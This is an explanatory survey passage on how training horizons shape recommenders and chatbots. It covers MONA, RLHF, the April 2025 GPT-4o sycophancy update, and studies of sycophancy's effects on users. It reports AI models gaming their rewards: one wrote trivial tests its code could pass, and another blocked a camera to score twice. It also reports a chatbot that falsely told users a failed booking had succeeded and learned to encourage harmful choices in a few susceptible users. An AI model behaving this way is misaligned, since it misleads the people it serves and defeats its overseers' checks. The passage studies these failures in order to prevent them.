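Research on recommenders soon turned to users' preferences themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Micah Carroll, was among the works to warn that training a system to satisfy people's future preferences will push it to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Its experiments used simulated users. The researchers inferred each user's preferences from their history and learned how those preferences change, assuming a known link between what people prefer and what they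 choose. Their reference point was how preferences would change without the recommender, which is the basis of one of the eight options above. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the reinforcement learning recommenders now in use discover harmful ways of influencing users over the long term.

### Myopia as a safeguard

If long-horizon training can reward a system for changing people, one response is to keep the training myopic and get foresight from somewhere else. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant for future AI systems whose plans people may not be able to follow, and the paper's experiments don't involve recommenders.

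The method addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. It specifically targets hacking that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Changing someone's tastes and then profiting from the new ones fits this description.

A far-sighted system adds the immediate reward to a learned estimate of all later rewards. MONA replaces that estimate with an overseer's judgement:

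$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\left(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an opinion of how much the action will help later. In the earlier example, clickbait earns 1.0 now and a sound article earns 0.6. If an editor gives the sound article 0.5 points of approval and clickbait none, the sound article totals 1.1 and clickbait 1.0. The system then makes the far-sighted choice because the editor understood its consequences. It can't learn from data that trust is profitable or that conspiracy theorists are.

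In principle, the method need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the true later return under the best policy, the myopic system is optimal. If the approval equals the later return under an expert's policy, the system does at least as well as the expert, by the same argument as for the policy improvement step described earlier.

Their theorem about incentives says when a system has a *control incentive* over some quantity, meaning that its action can affect its own objective by way of that quantity. An ordinary reinforcement learning system acting at step *i* has control incentives over the state and reward at that step and at every later one. A MONA system has them only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces cause and effect. Under MONA, today's recommendation still affects tomorrow's reader, but that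 effect doesn't change the recommendation's score.

This doesn't contradict Carroll and colleagues' conclusion that myopic systems can influence people, because their definition of influence includes side effects. A click model has no control incentive over a reader's future trust, but it damages that trust whenever clickbait gets the most clicks. Myopia also doesn't help someone who has already changed. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, showing him more of the same gives an immediate reward of 100 and stopping gives −100, so a myopic system continues. An overseer who wanted it to stop would have to raise the reward for stopping by more than 200 points.

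### Tests with code and boxes

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming problems, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The main reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat in two steps, by writing correct but trivial tests and then code that did little more than pass them.

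Both training methods used the same rewards on 649 problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning counted the reward for the code towards the decision about which tests to write, while MONA counted only the score for the tests themselves. The model was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was cheating heavily. When given the task of sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version sorted the list. The correct code was only eight characters longer, which added 0.016 points to the length penalty, but even that small difference favoured the cheat once the tests no longer checked the sorting. Over ten runs, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on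 the reward it was optimising but lower on a separate set of thorough tests.

The other experiment used a 4 × 4 grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. The agent can instead block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

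The researchers based the approval on how valuable each move would be to an agent that behaved as intended. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors it performed well without cheating at some horizons. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons stayed safe. The safe horizon therefore depends on the length of the shortest harmful plan. The researchers knew that length because they had designed the game, but nobody knows it for a population of users.

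*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for the neural network version of this game, taken from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also ran a small pilot in which the approval came from a model trained on examples rather than from an exact calculation.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
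| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows differ greatly, but the exact approval came from a policy that already solved the game perfectly, which real overseers don't have. The pilot is closer to their situation, but its agent mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that can't do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the zero in the last row is not very reassuring. The pilot also ran for only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and longer training might have produced an agent that could do the task or one that cheated.

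Farquhar and colleagues chose these settings to make multi-step cheating likely. In another setting, a series of auctions, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but never did so consistently, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

### Limits of the approach

MONA does not protect against cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer. A flattering reply from a chatbot is another example, as is clickbait that the overseer fails to mark down. The system also still has an incentive to win approval, which it may do by persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one.

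The size of a step therefore matters a lot. An overseer can fairly easily judge a step in which a video app makes one recommendation. But if the app selects a whole evening's viewing in one step, that step could contain the entire plan for changing someone's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

With myopic training, a system also fails to learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of Go that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took the move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. A learning app trained this way would likewise miss an odd-looking order of lessons that works extremely well. The researchers did not recommend MONA for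 the systems of early 2025, both because of this drawback and because they judged that people could still detect most reward hacking.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic system can take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to bring immediate reward, then take the next step for the same reason. Lengthening the horizon doesn't steadily improve results either. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

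The hardest part of applying MONA to a recommender would be producing the approval. MONA works only if approval reflects what the overseer expects to happen rather than what actually happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, multi-step cheating returned. At the extreme, calculating approval from real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

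That rules out most of the long-run estimates described in earlier sections. The bonus in Mazoure and colleagues' short-horizon method takes the same place in the formula as MONA's approval, but it comes from logs of what users did next. If converted users in those logs stayed longer, the bonus would reward conversion. An editor's forecasts avoid this problem, but no editor can rate billions of recommendations, so a model would have to learn to imitate the editor's ratings, as in Heath's pilot. Heath lists recommenders among the systems researchers should try MONA on next, and says the main difficulty will be building an approval signal that measures genuine value to the user instead of engagement.

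## Conversational assistants trained on immediate ratings

Flattery can work in a single reply, so giving a chatbot a short horizon does not prevent it. The usual way of training chatbots can even encourage flattery, because people often judge a reply before they know whether it has helped them.

### How ratings of single replies train a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, which generate text one short fragment, or *token*, at a time. To improve the replies, many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well on it. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply *y* in conversation *x*, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers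 $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the comparisons.

Training an assistant on immediate ratings is close to a contextual bandit problem. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward is the predicted rating. Training accounts for how each word affects the rest of the reply, but the reward leaves out the user's next message and whatever they do after closing the app.

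In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that high scores for every reply don't guarantee a good conversation. Someone writing an article might get an introduction and a conclusion that raters like separately but that don't fit together. Asking what tone the writer wants could have prevented this, but a question looks less helpful than a finished paragraph.

### Misjudged replies and missing consequences

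Raters sometimes misjudge the reply itself, for example by missing a factual error or enjoying an undeserved compliment. In other cases they judge the reply correctly, but the rating doesn't reflect its consequences, as when a well-written plan for confronting a manager gets someone fired. Training over a longer horizon can help only with the second problem. If raters like invented references, adding up their ratings over ten replies still rewards the chatbot for inventing them.

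Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people rate advice partly by predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can change the prediction. For example, a chatbot can earn a high rating from a customer who wants an 8K television by falsely telling her that a certain model has 8K resolution, because her rating includes the enjoyment she expects from the television.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

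On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to memory, the use of fresher data, and an added reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that, together, these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can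 favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. People seemed to like the new version in a small A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user results were positive. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

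Neither account gives figures or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. The episode is only partly a case of myopia. The flattery was obvious within days, so a direct test for it could have caught the problem without following users for months. The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback the company had just added to training. A team that trains a recommender on clicks and then evaluates it by click-through rate makes the same mistake.

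OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, though neither account explains how it would measure this. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good. Sycophancy remained a problem for other developers too. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

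### Training on feedback from susceptible users

A chatbot trained on ratings from the people it talks to can learn to tailor its replies to whoever will rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

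In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that they might not want to travel after all.

In another scenario, simulated users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held with other cues. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, since an average score can easily hide harm to so few users.

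The obvious fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

In one scenario, counting later ratings gave a chatbot a new incentive to encourage harmful choices. A user unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice, decided whether to do it, and then continued the conversation. The researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it at first and rate the next reply more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Its reward for the first reply included the second rating but not the damage to the user's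 health, so the slightly longer horizon was still far too short. In exploratory tests with horizons of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons made this behaviour worse.

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users and describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic. They also chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour to earn good ratings. The experiments therefore don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a chatbot can learn to treat a small group of users badly while its average results look fine.

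### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues propose asking people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the outcomes.

Their main test was an online shop. The chatbot could see a table of features for three products, but the customer could not. A simulated customer asked questions, chose a product or bought nothing, and then learned whether the product met her needs. A simulated judge then compared two such experiences. One large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons and others on ratings given before the outcome.

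They also calculated a *true utility*, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $1,600 when a $1,000 television would have been suitable gives a true utility of 0.625.

In the simulations, training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised its satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B:

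| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence for hindsight ratings in a simple shop, although the participants had no real need for the products and chose from a few fixed questions with pre-written answers.

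The method tolerates some errors in the simulation because of where those errors come from. Let *z* be the person's state of mind after the chat, *s* the true state of the world (such as the television's actual resolution), and *U* the benefit she goes on to receive. The two kinds of rating correspond to

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

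In the foresight version, *s* comes from the person's beliefs, *b*, which the chatbot can change by exaggerating. In the hindsight version, *s* comes from the simulator, $P^W$. If the simulator is never given what the chatbot said about the television, the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing the television to it. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

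Even independent errors can train the chatbot to give bad advice. If a simulator wrongly predicts that cheap laptops last ten years, the chatbot will learn to recommend them. The shop also had a table with the right answers, but no such table exists for what happens to people who leave their jobs.

The researchers also proved a limit on the error from looking at only the first *N* steps of the consequences. When comparing two policies, it is at most

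$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for *N* = 0, about 3.1 for *N* = 10 and 0.05 for *N* = 50. The limit covers only consequences after the rater stops looking, and assumes that the earlier ones are accurate. Hindsight ratings also reward outcomes, which MONA deliberately avoids, so a chatbot could still get higher ratings by changing what a person wants.

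### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating the next few turns. Let $h_j$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $m_j$ the chatbot's reply, *f* the turns that follow, and *g* what the user is trying to achieve. The reward is

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\right]$$

The score $R^*$ combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a user with a hidden goal. The result is an estimate of the Q-function, so training on it resembles the policy improvement step described earlier.

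In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The original model writes a program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The CollabLLM version first asks what she needs. A judge shown only the immediate reply preferred the finished program, but the multi-turn reward was much higher for the question because it led to code that worked.

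The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated conversations about documents, code and mathematics. Task performance rose by an average of 18.5% compared with the same model instructed to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest, with accuracy in mathematics, for example, rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. On the document task, training with a reward that included future turns gave better results than training with the same reward without them, which suggests that the longer horizon itself helped. But the test, like the training, used simulated users.

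The team also asked 201 people to write documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. This is more convincing evidence that the training helped, but no group used a model trained on the same reward without looking ahead, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the longer horizon.

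If the simulated user is more patient than real people, the chatbot will learn to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants also complained that it asked for information they had already given. An unrealistic simulated user could explain this, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

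Other forms of multi-turn preference training score whole conversations. According to Wu and colleagues, these methods mostly learn from past conversations and do not estimate the effect of each reply. If the conversations come from real people, the training doesn't depend on a simulated future. However, a good rating for ten turns doesn't show which reply was responsible, so training may reward a flattering remark when it was an earlier correction that helped. Neither these methods nor CollabLLM measure what happens after the conversation ends, so they can't penalise advice that goes wrong the following week.

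### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o told to treat their behaviour as justified, and half to a version told to treat it as unjustified. People with the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

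These results cast doubt on fixing myopia by optimising for return visits. In the clickbait example, bad articles eventually drove readers away, so a longer horizon favoured better ones. But if flattery makes people return more often, a longer horizon will reward more flattery.

In the experiment, people reported their intentions straight after one chat, and the only evidence of dependence was their answer to a question about future use. The experiment also compared flattery with criticism, so the difference could come partly from people resenting the critical version. The version of the paper published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment in which telling people that a reply came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference to these effects. It also reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

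In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. The study found no difference between chatbots in emotional well-being.

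The effects are small, and three weeks may be too short to tell whether they grow or fade. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mainly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style may therefore not reduce sycophancy.

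### Longer studies of chatbot use

It is harder to find out whether using chatbots at all is good for people. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to more use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study also can't show what would have happened without one.

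The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of the chatbot. For the same amount of use, people with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voice versions also increased use, to about 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect that voice has by increasing use, and the people compared may differ in other ways. A company choosing between voice and text would need to know the overall difference in loneliness and dependence.

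*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 people answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the missing answers. The study also did not randomly assign people to use companions, so loneliness could again be a cause of use as well as a result.

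High ratings don't always mean that advice changes what people do. In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026), people found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet they made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, talked to a human or received no advice. Personal advice may have more influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. According to that study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being.

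Chatbots designed for a specific problem have produced some benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session meant to change how people thought about a separation. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the treatment group and 7.3 in the control group, a smaller difference than after a week. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, students with a well-being app did slightly better on loneliness and belonging than those without it. Both trials measured outcomes that mattered to the user, and did so after the conversations had ended.

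### What carries over from recommenders

Many of the checks for recommenders also work for chatbots. Long holdouts work as long as the team assigns people, not single conversations, to each version. The team should report results separately for heavy users and for people who may be easy to influence. Testing several strengths of a behaviour also helps, as Pandora did with advertisements. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this over 20 daily sessions, using chatbots that ranged from avoiding a relationship with the user to seeking one.

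The single-swap test also applies to conversational assistants, except that it swaps one reply instead of one recommendation. CollabLLM does this with simulated users, and a company could check the result by randomising some replies to real users.

Evaluating a new chatbot from old logs is much harder, because a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of replies. Importance sampling weights each logged reply by the product of its probability ratios, one per token. If a new model makes each token of a logged 200-token reply 5% more likely, that reply gets a weight of about 17,000 (1.05²⁰⁰). The method would be practically useless on a log with several such replies per person.

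The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a good outcome. For some requests this is easy, since a company can check whether a booking exists or whether code runs. But suppose someone asks whether to leave her partner. She will never find out how the other choice would have gone, and her later opinion may reflect what the chatbot persuaded her to value. The reply also affects her partner, who never rates it. A randomised experiment could compare average outcomes between two versions of the chatbot, but somebody would still have to decide whether to measure users' happiness, their income or how often they see their children.

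Return visits are even more ambiguous as a sign of benefit for a conversational assistant than for a news site. Someone who comes back every night may be making progress with a difficult course, or may be talking to the assistant instead of calling her friends.

For advice whose results can't be checked, a company could ask a random sample of users a month later what they did and whether they would want the same advice again. The sample should include people who have stopped using the chatbot. If people who regret following the advice are less likely to answer, the results will look too good, so the company should also compare response rates between versions of the chatbot.

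Some tests for flattery need no follow-up. Cheng and colleagues gave language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A developer can run a test like this before every release to see whether a new reward has raised that figure.
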